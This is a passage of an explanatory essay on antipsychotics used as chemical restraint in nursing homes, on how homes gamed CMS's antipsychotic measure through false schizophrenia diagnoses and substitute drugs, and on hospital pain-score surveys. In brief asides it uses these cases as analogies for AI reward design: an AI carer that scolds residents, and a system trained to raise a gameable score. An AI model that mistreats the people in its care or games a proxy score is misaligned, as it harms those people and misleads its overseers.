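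The same review found that the newer drugs roughly doubled the risk of sleepiness. This makes the benefit harder to interpret, since a drowsy patient can score as well on an agitation scale as a calm one.

In 2023 brexpiprazole became the first antipsychotic approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for agitation in Alzheimer's disease. In one of the drug's trials, Lee, Slomkowski and colleagues (2023) used the Cohen-Mansfield inventory, the same scale as the Norwegian pain trial. Scores fell by 22.6 points on the drug and 17.3 on placebo, so most of the improvement came without the drug. The difference of about 5 points is a little less than the Norwegian team got with painkillers, though the Norwegian trial had no placebo and the patients differed.

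The FDA has required a boxed warning, its most serious kind, on the newer antipsychotics since 2005 and on the older ones since 2008. It based the first warning on 17 placebo-controlled trials, most about ten weeks long. In these trials, 4.5% of dementia patients on the drugs died, compared with 2.6% on placebo, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Nursing home patients put at risk by antipsychotic drugs, IG says*. That is roughly one extra death for every 53 people treated. Brexpiprazole also carries the warning. CMS's manual also lists confusion, immobility, falls and hip fractures among the harms of psychiatric drugs in general.

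### The case for prescribing them

Some doctors who know these figures still see reasons to prescribe the drugs. Kenneth Brubaker, a board member of the medical directors' association, said in PBS NewsHour's *Audit Finds Widespread Use Of Anti-Psychotic Drugs In Nursing Homes* (2011) that drugs were sometimes understandable "when you're in the trenches and you've tried everything else". He also asked people to think of the other patients. A study of ten nursing homes in New York State estimated that one resident in five was involved in an altercation in a given month, according to Michigan Public (2026). Staff also have a duty to protect a frail woman whose neighbour keeps coming into her room and hitting her.

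The American Psychiatric Association calls the benefits "at best small" in its guideline, but accepts that the drugs can be appropriate when symptoms are severe, dangerous or significantly distressing to the patient. It recommends that staff first look for causes and try other approaches and, if they use the drugs, give the lowest dose for a short time.

The best evidence for the clinicians' view comes from a trial of stopping the drug. Devanand, Mintzer and colleagues (2012), in *Relapse Risk after Discontinuation of Risperidone in Alzheimer's Disease*, gave risperidone to patients with psychosis or agitation and kept the 110 who had clearly improved. They then switched some of them to a placebo without telling them. Over the next 16 weeks, 60% of those on placebo relapsed, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the drug. So risperidone can help some patients even if its average benefit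 is close to zero, and doctors who see those patients improve are seeing a real effect.

The relapses also show that the drug had not removed the cause. It may have soothed the patients or only suppressed their behaviour, depending on how they felt while taking it. Suppose a man believes every night that strangers have broken into his room. If the drug stops the delusion, or his terror, he would probably be grateful, perhaps even at the risk of an earlier death. If it only leaves him too drowsy to call out, he has gained very little. His nurse may struggle to tell which has happened, but she has a better chance than anyone who sees only his score.

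### How common the practice is

In 2001 HHS OIG reported reassuring findings on how often nursing homes used psychiatric drugs as restraints, which the Senate's committee on ageing had asked it to investigate. Nurses, a geriatric psychiatrist and a pharmacist reviewed the records of 485 residents taking psychiatric drugs other than antidepressants. They judged the use appropriate for 85% of residents and inappropriate for 8%, and the records for the other 7% had too little information to judge. The usual problems were excessive doses and drugs continued for too long or without evidence of benefit. The reviewers could not establish that any of these cases was a chemical restraint.

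That finding deserves weight because the sample was random and nearly all the homes cooperated. But the reviewers relied on the homes' own records, and a nurse who sedates a resident to get a quiet shift is unlikely to record that reason. Standards were also different then. Federal guidelines accepted long-term antipsychotics for dementia with harmful agitation, and the FDA didn't issue its warning until four years later.

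Ten years later the same office was much more critical. HHS OIG's *Medicare Atypical Antipsychotic Drug Claims for Elderly Nursing Home Residents* (2011) covers the first half of 2007, when 14% of 2.1 million older residents had at least one Medicare claim for a newer antipsychotic. Of these claims, 83% were for conditions the FDA had not approved the drugs to treat, and 88% were for people with dementia, the group the warning covers. These two figures don't measure misuse, though people often quote them as if they did. Doctors may lawfully prescribe a drug for an unapproved use, and some of these patients may have benefited. A better measure is the 22% of drugs that were given in breach of CMS's own rules against unnecessary medication, for example at too high a dose. Levinson thought that most doctors and homes had the patients' interests in mind.

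Human Rights Watch visited 109 nursing homes in six states and interviewed 323 people, including 74 residents, for its report *They Want Docile* (2018). It estimated that in an average week American nursing homes gave antipsychotics to more than 179,000 people who had no diagnosis for which the FDA had approved the drugs. The title comes from a former nursing home social worker, who said that homes "don't want behaviors. They want docile." Another said that one of the most common reasons for a prescription was that a resident kept crying out for help. An 81-year-old man in Texas said that the drugs left him unable to talk, and that when he asked not to be given them, staff threatened to remove him from the home.

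Human Rights Watch mostly chose homes that used the drugs more than average, and could not see most residents' medical records. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what happens in such homes and how residents experience it, but they cannot show how often it happens nationwide.

The most recent national estimate also includes people living at home. Yang, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Prescribing Patterns of Potentially Inappropriate CNS-Active Medications in Older Adults*, linked a national survey to Medicare claims from 2013 to 2021. They counted anyone prescribed a drug from any of five risky classes for at least 28 days. These classes included antipsychotics, sleeping pills and tranquillisers such as diazepam. The sample was about 4,800 people, according to NIH's *People with dementia prescribed risky drugs* (2026). One in four people with dementia had such a prescription, compared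 with 17% of people with normal cognition.

"Potentially inappropriate" means that the drug is on a list of medicines that older people should generally avoid, not that someone reviewed the case and found the prescription wrong. More than two-thirds of the people taking these drugs in 2021 had no documented reason for them, but UCLA Health's *One in four older Americans with dementia prescribed risky brain-altering drugs* (2026) notes that the claims may leave out clinical details such as agitation. Among all the Medicare patients in the study, with or without dementia, use of the five classes together fell from 20% to 16%, but antipsychotic use rose from 2.6% to 3.6%.

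| Source | Whom it covers | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS OIG (2001) | Residents on psychiatric drugs other than antidepressants | Use that reviewers judged inappropriate | 8%, with 7% unclear |
| HHS OIG (2011) | Nursing home residents aged 65 and over | At least one claim for a newer antipsychotic in six months | 14% |
| HHS OIG (2011) | Newer antipsychotics claimed for those residents | Drugs given against CMS's rules | 22% |
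| Human Rights Watch (2018) | All nursing home residents | People given antipsychotics without an approved diagnosis | Over 179,000 a week |
| Yang and colleagues (2026) | People with dementia in traditional Medicare | A prescription from any of five risky classes | 25% |

These figures show that antipsychotics remained common in nursing homes despite the 1987 law and the FDA's warning. In 2018, 23% of long-stay residents had a Medicare claim for one, according to the Center for Medicare Advocacy. None of the figures is a count of chemical restraints, which would require knowing why each resident got the drug, what it did to them and what else the staff could have tried. The figures also do not form a trend, since each covers different people and different drugs. Homes can also keep residents out of the official count, for example by falsely diagnosing them with schizophrenia.

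### Inside forty inspections

Nursing home inspectors can ask staff why a resident is on a drug, and staff sometimes give the reason. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes’ Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents* (2026) draws on 40 such inspections. HHS OIG chose these inspections because they focused on antipsychotics, and it does not present them as typical. They date from 2018 to 2021, according to LeadingAge, a trade body for non-profit homes. HHS OIG has since announced a nationwide analysis.

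A home in Virginia gave an antipsychotic to a woman with dementia because she yelled at night. Her family said she got upset when staff took a long time to answer her call light. In another home, a woman disliked the spray of the shower and was much calmer when an aide poured the water from a cup. The home still gave her antipsychotics for her behaviour, and nobody added this to her care plan. A 102-year-old woman resisted when staff changed her brief, but a nurse had found that she cooperated if someone explained what was happening. She was also on an antipsychotic, which the nurse said did not really work.

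In another home, a man with dementia became slightly more agitated, so his doctor raised his dose. He turned out to have pneumonia. He came back from hospital much better and even singing, but nobody reviewed the higher dose. Suppressing distress can hide its cause. If the drug had quietened him sooner, the staff might have taken longer to find the infection.

Some nursing homes drugged residents who had no troublesome behaviour to suppress. Nurses in Louisiana gave an 88-year-old an extra dose on most nights, although the doctor had ordered it only if needed and the records showed no disruption. One nurse said they wanted to "keep it smooth sailing". In Pennsylvania, a woman over 100 got an antipsychotic because she carried dolls and talked happily about her babies, although she was already content and the drug could only have made her quieter.

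### Marjorie Tingley

Most disputes over these drugs are less one-sided than that. *Drugs Are Widely Used To Sedate Dementia Patients* (Rau, 2026), a KFF Health News investigation reprinted in The Gilmer Mirror, describes one of them. Marjorie Tingley, 85, lived in the dementia unit of Vista Grande Villa, a senior living community in Michigan. In December 2024 the unit sent her sons an urgent email saying she was a major safety threat and asking for permission to sedate her.

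The grounds came from its behaviour logs, which recorded that on at least ten days in the previous month, Tingley had hit, kicked or elbowed aides who were trying to change her briefs, dress her, bathe her or take her to the toilet. The danger to the aides was real, but every incident happened while somebody was undressing or handling her, which suggests that the handling may have been the trigger. She may have been in pain when they moved her, or frightened because she no longer knew who they were. Rau gives both as common reasons for aggression in dementia. A log that only counts incidents can't show which it was. If the incidents later become less frequent, the log also can't show whether gentler washing or sedation was the reason.

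Her son Mark was worried about the FDA's warning. His brother David told Rau that the home "just wanted to have her drugged up" because someone in that state is much easier to look after. The sons sometimes gave in over the medication and sometimes resisted. The administrators began calling 911 after altercations, and ambulances took her to the emergency room. After four trips the home gave her 30 days' notice to leave, and it sent her to hospital four more times while the family looked for another place. According to an ambulance record, an administrator said, "I want her out of here." Tingley died of Alzheimer's disease in January 2025, less than two weeks after moving. Rau reports nothing that links her death to a drug.

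The family sued, alleging among other things that the emergency trips were retaliation. Vista Grande denies this. It calls the drugs "routine medication" and says it sent her to hospital because her family would not let it treat her on site. A judge has dismissed the negligence claim on legal grounds, and the remaining claims are due to go to trial early in 2027 if mediation fails.

A low dose may well have helped Tingley. Ten days of violence in a month might meet the psychiatrists' standard if the staff had first looked for causes and tried other approaches, but it is unclear from Rau's account whether they had. Her sons were best placed to say what she would have wanted, but they had to decide under the threat that she would lose her place. The 1987 Act may not have protected her either, because it covers nursing homes, and most dementia units of this kind are part of assisted living,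 which the states regulate.

### Who gains from a quiet resident

Aides benefit most directly, since a sedated resident does not hit them or call for them. The home benefits because it needs fewer aides. Other residents sleep better and may be safer. Relatives upset by the resident's distress may be relieved to see her calm. The resident herself benefits only if she feels better, and she alone bears the extra risk of dying.

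A nursing home pays for the time its aides spend explaining, waiting or fetching a cup, whereas Medicare often pays for the drug. Twenty extra minutes of this a day would take up about a seventh of the 2.3 hours of aide time that an average resident gets, while handing over a tablet takes a moment. One director of nursing told inspectors that medication was always the first approach because it was "fastest and easiest".

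Human Rights Watch's *Why Are Nursing Homes Drugging Dementia Patients Without Their Consent* (2018) describes making up for understaffing as perhaps the most significant reason for the misuse of antipsychotics. Experts cited in the organisation's longer study put the minimum for adequate care at 4.1 to 4.8 hours of nursing time per resident per day. KFF put the average for 2025 at 3.85 hours, and almost a thousand homes had reported less than three when Human Rights Watch did its research. A psychiatrist in one of the inspected homes said that a man with dementia who got an antipsychotic injection every month "would do fine without the medication", but that the staff lacked the manpower to deal with behaviours.

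This testimony does not show how much drug use would fall if homes hired more aides. Some of the misuse clearly had other causes. Pouring water from a cup takes hardly longer than using a shower nozzle, and the Louisiana nurses were medicating residents who gave them no trouble. Training and habit also matter. A director of nursing in Kansas told Human Rights Watch that her home had halved its antipsychotic use in six months. Before that, half of the residents had been on the drugs, although only a tenth had a mental illness.

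Short staffing makes every other cause worse. An aide with ten people to get to bed can't spend half an hour finding out why one of them is shouting, even if she knows she should. She may come to see the shouting itself as the problem. Hannah Flamm, who worked on the Human Rights Watch study, told The Independent that staff often justify the drugs because they mistake urgent expressions of pain or distress for disruptive behaviour. A resident can end up sedated even if nobody on the shift wishes her harm.

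## How nursing homes gamed the antipsychotic measure

A designer who objects to an AI carer's scolding can penalize it and leave the rest of the reward unchanged. CMS did something similar with nursing homes. It scored them on how many residents took antipsychotics, which some homes used to keep residents calm, and a lower number earned a better score. It never scored calmness itself, and homes still had the same reasons to want quiet residents. Their response shows what can happen when a regulator counts only one means of suppressing distress.

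The 40 inspections that HHS OIG reviewed took place after CMS had begun publishing the score, and they clearly show pressure to keep residents quiet. Staff at the Virginia home that drugged a woman for yelling at night also regularly made a male resident sit in his wheelchair when he wanted to stay in bed. He kept trying to get back into bed, so the home gave him an antipsychotic to "calm him down". A nursing home psychiatrist told an inspector that the drugs were more for the benefit of the staff.

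### The measure and the campaign behind it

In March 2012 CMS launched the National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes with state agencies, nursing homes and advocacy groups. Its first target was a 15% cut in antipsychotic use nationwide (Cioltan, Alshehri and colleagues, 2017, *Variation in use of antipsychotic medications in nursing homes*). The campaign trained staff to calm residents without drugs, and inspectors examined prescriptions more closely. CMS began publishing each home's antipsychotic rate that July and added it to the star ratings in 2015.

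The published rate is a simple percentage:

$$\text{rate} = 100 \times \frac{\text{counted residents given an antipsychotic in the past seven days}}{\text{all counted residents}}$$

The measure covers antipsychotic use among a home's long-stay residents in the seven days before each resident's MDS assessment, excluding residents with schizophrenia, Huntington's disease or Tourette's syndrome. The home fills in the MDS, so it supplied both the prescriptions and the diagnoses used to calculate its score. CMS left out any resident the home had marked as having schizophrenia, even if nothing else in her records supported the diagnosis. It has since begun to audit these diagnoses and check them against insurance claims.

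The exclusions had a good reason: without the one for schizophrenia, a home that took in many people with the illness would have looked like a bad home. The other two conditions hardly matter in practice, since schizophrenia made up 98% of the excluded diagnoses in the sample studied in *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use* (Chen and Grabowski, 2023).

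The campaign far exceeded its target on its own measure. The national rate fell from 23.9% at the end of 2011 to 14.2% in the second quarter of 2025, according to CMS's *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes*. Almost all of the fall had happened by the second quarter of 2019. The rate was then 14.3%, as Crystal, Jarrín and colleagues (2020) report in *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes Campaign*.

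### How a home could lower its rate

Suppose a home has 100 long-stay residents, 30 of whom take antipsychotics. Five of the 30 have schizophrenia, which excludes them from the measure, and nobody else has a diagnosis that would. The home adds a schizophrenia diagnosis to the records of 12 others on antipsychotics, then switches another 8 from antipsychotics to a sedative that CMS doesn't count.

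| | On antipsychotics | Counted in the rate | Published rate | On either kind of drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 25 of 95 | 26.3% | 30 |
| After 12 new diagnoses | 30 | 13 of 83 | 15.7% | 30 |
| After 8 changes of drug | 22 | 5 of 83 | 6.0% | 30 |

The rate has fallen by more than three-quarters, but 30 people are still drugged. Another home might start from the same position, work out what was upsetting 20 of its residents, and take them off the drugs. Its published rate would be 5 in 95, or 5.3%. A family comparing the two homes on the CMS website would see almost the same rate for both.

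A new diagnosis improves the home's score only if the resident is on an antipsychotic. Recoding someone who is not taking one would raise the rate slightly, from 25 in 95 to 25 in 94. So a home that recodes residents for this purpose has to choose them by their prescriptions rather than their symptoms.

### False diagnoses

Schizophrenia usually appears in the teens or early adulthood and rarely in old age. But the New York Times investigation *Phony diagnoses hide high rates of drugging at nursing homes* (Thomas, Gebeloff and Silver-Greenberg, 2021) found that schizophrenia diagnoses among nursing home residents had risen by 70% since 2012, while delusions and hallucinations, the main signs of the illness, had become less common. One resident in nine now had the diagnosis, according to Justice in Aging's *Why Too Many Psychotropic Medications in Nursing Facilities*. Better treatment is unlikely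 to explain why symptoms fell as diagnoses rose, because homes were also reporting less use of antipsychotics, the main treatment.

HHS OIG's *Long-Term Trends of Psychotropic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* (2022) counted residents aged 65 and over whom a home had reported as having schizophrenia, although no doctor, hospital or clinic had billed Medicare for the illness that year or the year before. The number rose from 6,465 in 2015, when the measure entered the star ratings, to 19,009 in 2019. More than three-quarters of the 2019 group had a Medicare claim for an antipsychotic.

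These residents were very unevenly spread across homes. In 99 homes, at least a fifth of all residents had an unsupported diagnosis, and 88% of those homes were for-profit, compared with nearly three-quarters of homes nationally. One five-star home reported 36 residents with schizophrenia, but only 3 had a claim for it. Twenty-nine of the 36 were on antipsychotics, and none of those 29 counted in the home's rate.

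Claims data can't show why a home entered a diagnosis, but some staff told inspectors why. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026) draws on the same 40 inspections as its report on chemical restraint. A director of nursing said her home routinely added a schizophrenia diagnosis when its antipsychotic rate was high. Another said everyone knew that "schizophrenia will fix the Quality Measures". At a third home, a nurse practitioner added the diagnosis to the records of dozens of residents in one day, after a call telling him their drugs were "triggering something".

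One home's published rate fell from more than 80% to 5% within a few years while staff systematically added diagnoses. Recoding alone could produce that drop only if the home recoded nearly every resident on the drugs, because each recoded resident is removed from both the numerator and the denominator. If 80 of 100 residents were on the drugs, the home would have to recode 79 of them. HHS OIG does not say how many residents the home recoded, and the home may also have changed some prescriptions.

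Some homes altered assessments they had already sent to CMS. The rules allow homes to correct mistakes, and these homes said they were fixing typing or copying errors. Inspectors found that the original entries had been right. In one week, nurses at one home added schizophrenia to the records of at least five residents on antipsychotics, with no evidence that any clinician had diagnosed it.

Staff at several homes said the company that owned their home had told them to add schizophrenia diagnoses. They described training sessions on how to do this and how to change data that CMS already had. Two homes received instructions to record any resident on an antipsychotic as schizophrenic if the resident had one of more than 200 conditions in a "schizophrenia umbrella", including alcoholism, epilepsy and coma. Some staff who objected said their director of nursing refused to sign off on assessments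 until they gave in.

The false diagnoses also harmed residents' care. An 85-year-old was diagnosed with schizophrenia before anyone ran the laboratory tests that might have found an acute illness, which a physician assistant at the home later concluded was the more likely cause of the symptoms. Other residents had dementia but were treated for schizophrenia, so they missed out on dementia care. Families often did not know about the diagnoses. One court-appointed guardian, who had to report to a judge on a 78-year-old woman's condition, learned of her diagnosis from the inspectors' enquiries.

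HHS OIG chose these inspections partly because inspectors had already cited the homes for such diagnoses, so they are not evidence of how common the practice was. They do prove that some homes deliberately falsified diagnoses to improve a score.

### Switching to drugs that did not count

HHS OIG's 2022 study also tracked prescriptions. Between 2011 and 2019, the share of long-stay residents aged 65 and over with a Medicare claim for an antipsychotic fell from 31% to 22%, while the share with a claim for an anticonvulsant rose from 28% to 40%. Anticonvulsants treat epilepsy, but doctors also use some to stabilise mood or treat pain, and many make people drowsy. The share with a claim for any psychotropic drug, meaning one that affects mental processes and behaviour, stayed at about 80% over the nine years.

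CMS had foreseen the problem and told inspectors in its guidance that a home's use of other psychotropic drugs should not rise while it was cutting antipsychotics, unless residents medically needed the other drugs. But CMS published no measure of compliance with this rule. It did not monitor the use of mood-stabilising anticonvulsants at all, according to *Prescribing Trends and Associated Outcomes of Antiepileptic Drugs and Other Psychotropic Medications*.

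Other studies found the same pattern. Maust, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' National Partnership*, followed prescriptions in long-term care from 2009 to 2014. Their sample included about 637,000 people, according to McKnight's Long-Term Care News, a trade publication. Antipsychotic use had been falling before the Partnership began and fell no faster afterwards, while mood stabiliser use grew. ECRI's *Dementia Care* (2018) reports no high-quality evidence that mood stabilisers help with dementia symptoms.

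Among veterans with dementia in nursing homes, the share taking an antipsychotic or a benzodiazepine (a tranquilliser such as diazepam) fell by about 6 percentage points between 2009 and 2018. The share taking an anticonvulsant or other mood stabiliser rose by 17 points, according to *Good news, bad news on risky medication use in nursing homes*, from the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation. Gabapentin accounted for most of the increase.

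The 80% total is weak evidence that nursing homes simply swapped one sedative for another. It covers 19 categories of drug, including antidepressants, and a resident on several of them counts once. If a doctor stops a woman's antipsychotic and gives her nothing in its place, she stays in the 80% as long as she takes an antidepressant. Among the veterans, anticonvulsant use rose nearly three times as much as use of the other drugs fell, so something besides replacement must have driven part of the increase.

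Pain treatment is one possible explanation for the anticonvulsant prescriptions. Regulators have approved some anticonvulsants for nerve pain, and doctors sometimes prescribe them for other kinds of pain. If the woman who cries at six gets gabapentin and stops crying, her doctor may have prescribed it for her hip or to make her sleepy at that hour. The pharmacy's bill to Medicare would be the same either way, because these bills do not include a diagnosis. HHS OIG did not review medical records and acknowledged that it could not tell why doctors had prescribed the drugs.

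There is also evidence that homes did not switch wholesale to other drugs. Crystal and colleagues looked at sedative-hypnotics, a class that includes sleeping pills and would be an obvious substitute for a home that wanted quiet residents. Use fell from 6.3% of residents in 2011 to 3.6% in 2016. They concluded that closer attention to antipsychotics had made doctors more careful with other risky drugs. That may be right for sleeping pills, but it is hard to extend to anticonvulsants, which went from less common than antipsychotics to almost twice as common. Some homes probably did replace antipsychotics with anticonvulsants, but nobody has shown how many.

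### Leaving the drug off the form

A home can also lower its rate by not reporting a prescription. HHS OIG's *CMS Could Improve the Data It Uses To Monitor Antipsychotic Drugs* found that in 2018, 12,091 long-stay residents aged 65 and over had a Medicare claim for an antipsychotic, but their homes never reported one in the MDS.

Chen and Grabowski made a similar comparison, using quarterly records from 2018 and 2019 for 238,778 long-stay residents. When claims showed that a resident had a current supply of an antipsychotic, the home had reported the drug in 87.8% of cases. Homes reported other problems much less reliably in the same data. They reported 57% of the serious falls that HHS OIG checked, and earlier research that Chen and Grabowski cite found that they reported 58% of falls and 60% of pressure ulcers.

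Some of the missing antipsychotics have innocent explanations. The MDS question covers only seven days, so a nurse can truthfully answer no for a resident who stopped the drug the week before. A claim shows that a pharmacy filled a prescription, not that the resident took the drug. Some homes' computers fill in the answer automatically, while in others a nurse types it.

The errors also ran in both directions. In Chen and Grabowski's data, 25,740 quarterly records showed an antipsychotic in the claims but not in the MDS, and 30,380 showed one in the MDS but not in the claims. If homes had been hiding prescriptions on a large scale, the first number should have been much larger than the second. Earlier work they cite found that the gap between the two sources widened after 2012, so a few homes may have learned to leave prescriptions out. Overall, though, the errors look more like messy record-keeping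 than gaming.

The diagnosis data look quite different from the drug data. Homes reported schizophrenia without a supporting claim in 42,660 records, but failed to report a diagnosis that appeared in claims in only 8,835. Errors that favour the homes by nearly five to one are hard to explain as carelessness. The drug data may be fairly accurate because a home that can remove a resident from the measure with a diagnosis has little need to hide her prescription.

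An unsupported schizophrenia diagnosis isn't necessarily false. Chen and Grabowski searched one year of claims and found support for 54.8% of the diagnoses that homes reported. HHS OIG searched two calendar years and found support for just over two thirds. The samples differ, but the longer search may have found more because some residents have had schizophrenia for decades and can go a year without anyone billing for it. Records from private Medicare plans are also incomplete, which would make some genuine diagnoses look unsupported.

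### How much of the decline was real

Recoding cannot explain the fall in antipsychotic claims from 31% to 22%; far fewer residents were getting the drugs. HHS OIG calculated those figures from pharmacy bills and did not exclude anyone based on diagnosis, so false diagnoses and gaps in the MDS do not affect them.

Between 2011 and 2019, the published antipsychotic rate fell by 40% in relative terms, while antipsychotic claims fell by 29%. If the published rate had fallen only as fast as claims, it would have been about 17% in 2019 instead of 14.3%. Gaming and other distortions would account for the difference of 2.7 percentage points.

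Chen and Grabowski's data allow a second estimate. In roughly 30,000 of their 1.15 million records, the resident was on an antipsychotic and had a diagnosis, reported only by the home, that excluded them from the measure. If all these diagnoses were false, including the residents would have raised the rate by two to three percentage points. The two estimates agree well, but partly by luck, because the claims count anyone with a prescription at any time in the year while the published rate covers a single week, and some of the unsupported diagnoses were genuine or older than the measure. Still, the estimates suggest that recoding accounts for less than a third of the published fall, and perhaps much less.

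The decline was shallower in another respect, because residents who started an antipsychotic stayed on it almost as long as before. In *Impact of national partnership to improve dementia care on antipsychotic use duration*, Shireman, Roma and colleagues (2026) followed 43,668 new courses of treatment among residents with dementia between 2010 and 2017, for six months each. Residents spent an average of 125.9 days on the drug before the Partnership and 120.5 days after it, and adding the measure to the star ratings made no further difference. In every period, more than half of the residents were still on the drug at six months, although guidelines recommend that doctors try reducing it. The campaign seems to have worked mainly by making doctors slower to start the drugs.

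The study leaves out residents with any of the three excluded diagnoses, so it can't show what happened to people the homes had recoded. It also doesn't measure doses, and some residents may have stayed on the drug at a lower dose.

CMS may have caused only part of the real decline. Maust and colleagues found that it did not accelerate after 2012. Fashaw, Shireman and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Changing the CMS Nursing Home Compare 5-Star Ratings*, found that antipsychotic use among residents with dementia was already falling before the measure entered the ratings in 2015, and dropped again in the quarter it was added. The FDA's warning and years of bad publicity were also pushing use down. HHS OIG thinks CMS's monitoring probably contributed, which seems fair.

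We can't tell from these figures whether the residents who came off the drugs were better off. The closest evidence is in Crystal and colleagues' data. Between 2011 and 2016, antipsychotic use fell by 29% among all residents they counted, but by only 21% among those whom staff recorded as physically aggressive, as one would hope if doctors were keeping the drugs for the hardest cases. Over the same period, the share of residents recorded as physically aggressive fell from 5.4% to 4.1%. If only antipsychotics had been keeping residents calm, aggression should have risen as the drugs were withdrawn. But staff at the homes wrote those records, and anticonvulsants may have kept some residents quiet, so the evidence is encouraging but not conclusive.

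### How much of the coding was deliberate

Theresa Shireman, who led the study of treatment length, doubts that homes falsified many diagnoses. In her team's earlier research on residents with dementia in 13,000 homes, the share with one of the three excluded diagnoses rose from 2.2% to a peak of 2.9% between 2009 and 2018 (Brown University School of Public Health, *Brown Study Challenges Common Perceptions of Antipsychotic Use in Nursing Homes*, 2024). She told McKnight's Long-Term Care News (2024) that homes "did not resort to 'making up' diagnoses". She argues that the nurse who asks for a drug and the doctor who prescribes it both know about the FDA's warning and act as checks on each other.

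The finding helps limit estimates of how widespread the practice was, but her conclusion goes too far. A rise from 2.2% to 2.9% is an increase of about a third. Rates also went up in for-profit homes and down in non-profit ones, and an average over 13,000 homes would barely change if a hundred of them were falsifying diagnoses on a large scale. According to McKnight's, the residents in the study were newly admitted, so it would not detect homes recoding people who had lived there for years. Inspectors also found examples of both her safeguards failing. One medical director diagnosed schizophrenia in a 77-year-old he had neither seen nor evaluated, and admitted he did it because he had already prescribed the drug.

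Some doctors would have had a reason to invent diagnoses even without the star rating or a published rate from CMS. A pharmacist must review each resident's drugs every month and question any antipsychotic that lacks a suitable diagnosis. Inspectors also ask about these drugs, and some medical directors told them that they had used the diagnosis to satisfy the pharmacy or avoid a citation. One director called schizoaffective disorder, a related illness that homes used in the same way, "a wastebasket diagnosis".

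Bipolar disorder offers a rough way to separate the motives for adding a diagnosis. The FDA has approved antipsychotics for it, so the diagnosis can justify a prescription, but CMS still counts residents with the diagnosis in the measure, so it doesn't improve a home's star rating. Crystal and colleagues found that the share of residents with a bipolar diagnosis rose from 3.3% to 4.1% between 2011 and 2016, an increase of about a quarter. Psychiatric diagnoses were evidently increasing for reasons unrelated to the rating, whether because sicker people were entering the homes or because doctors wanted to justify the drugs. The 70% rise in schizophrenia diagnoses that the New York Times reported is much larger, though it covers a longer period, so the rating may also have contributed to it.

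The new diagnoses were unevenly distributed among residents. After the Partnership began, schizophrenia diagnoses rose significantly among Black residents with dementia, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health's *Schizophrenia diagnosis rises among Black nursing home residents*. A separate study of nearly 3 million residents with dementia also found that schizophrenia diagnoses grew after CMS began publishing the rate. Its researchers asked for a review of policies that may reward inaccurate diagnoses and widen racial disparities, HMP Global Learning Network reported. Crystal and colleagues found that antipsychotic use fell by 36% among Black residents and 28% among white residents. But they followed CMS in excluding anyone with schizophrenia, so some of the larger drop among Black residents may only mean that more of them were no longer counted.

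In *How the DNS Can Lead Risk Mitigation for Schizophrenia Diagnoses*, published by AAPACN, an association of nursing home nurses, one contributor acknowledges that some doctors used to supply schizophrenia diagnoses to "help out" homes, and that a few still do. Another, a director of nursing in Washington State, says that homes with inaccurate diagnoses are not always trying to game the system.

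Deliberate gaming and good-faith charting can occur in the same home. In some of the inspected homes, the electronic records system flagged every resident on an antipsychotic without a schizophrenia diagnosis and prompted the nurse to add one. Whoever designed that alert presumably knew what it was for, but a nurse who answered it at the end of a long shift may have thought she was filling a gap in the chart.

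## What satisfaction scores and complaint rates leave out

Satisfaction scores and complaints leave out bad care that people don't remember or don't feel able to report. They ought still to be harder to game than the antipsychotic measure, because they come from patients, residents and their families. Nursing homes could game the antipsychotic measure because they supplied the data for it.

When an aide scolds the woman who cries at six, this lowers a satisfaction score only if the survey includes people like her, she remembers the scolding when asked, and she answers frankly. A complaint takes more effort, because nobody will ask her for one. She has to know that she can complain and whom to tell, and believe that the aide won't punish her for it.

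### Asking hospital patients about pain

American hospitals have already had a long argument about whether a satisfaction score was harming patients. A random sample of patients receives a survey called HCAHPS after they go home. It used to include three questions about pain, which covered whether the patient had needed medicine for it, how often it was well controlled, and how often staff did everything they could to help with it (Pain News Network, *Medicare Pain Questions Being Dropped in 2017*). CMS began publishing hospitals' pain scores in 2008 and using the survey to help set their payments in 2012.

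Many doctors thought that this encouraged hospitals to hand out addictive opioids. One hospital doctor, interviewed for *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic*, said that "we do not want to have 'not satisfied' in the pain question". CMS meant the survey to measure the hospital as a whole, but KFF Health News' *Doctors Wrestle With Mixed Messages When Deciding Whether To Prescribe Painkillers* reports that hospitals often paid individual doctors partly based on patient ratings.

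In 2016 CMS decided to take the pain questions out of the payment formula to "eliminate any financial pressure clinicians may feel to overprescribe medications", though it said there was "no empirical evidence of such an effect", according to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *CMS Removes Pain Management Questions from HCAHPS Survey* (2016). From January 2018 the survey asked how often staff had talked to patients about their pain, a change that the U.S. Pain Foundation opposed. A 2018 law on opioids required CMS to remove these questions too, and it dropped them for patients discharged from October 2019, as CMS's *HCAHPS Update Training* (2019) explains. CMS said that asking about these conversations could still pressure staff to prescribe.

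The studies mostly suggest that prescribing more opioids would not have raised a hospital's score. Jay Lee and colleagues compared 47 Michigan hospitals, using records of 31,481 surgical patients from 2012 to 2014. The Hospitalist reported that 69.5% of patients said their pain was always well controlled in the fifth of hospitals that prescribed the fewest opioids, compared with 69.1% in the fifth that prescribed the most. *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy* (Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021) found that satisfaction scores did not change when a New York hospital cut its opioid prescribing after hip surgery. The study had only 25 patients from after the change, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. KFF Health News mentions another study that found slightly higher scores where doctors prescribed more, though its researchers warned that the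 difference could have other causes.

The Michigan result is also less decisive than it looks. Lee's team counted prescriptions from pharmacy claims, which mostly record pills for patients to take at home, while the survey covered pain during the hospital stay. Patients often don't take all the pills they are prescribed. AJMC's *HCAHPS Pain Scores Not Associated With Opioid Prescribing After Surgery* cites a study in which they took 28% of what surgeons had prescribed. A hospital could therefore send patients home with far too many opioids without affecting its pain score.

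Doctors may still have prescribed more because they believed it would help their scores. Such a belief can change what people do even if it is false, but training a system on the score would push it towards prescribing only if prescribing really raised the score.

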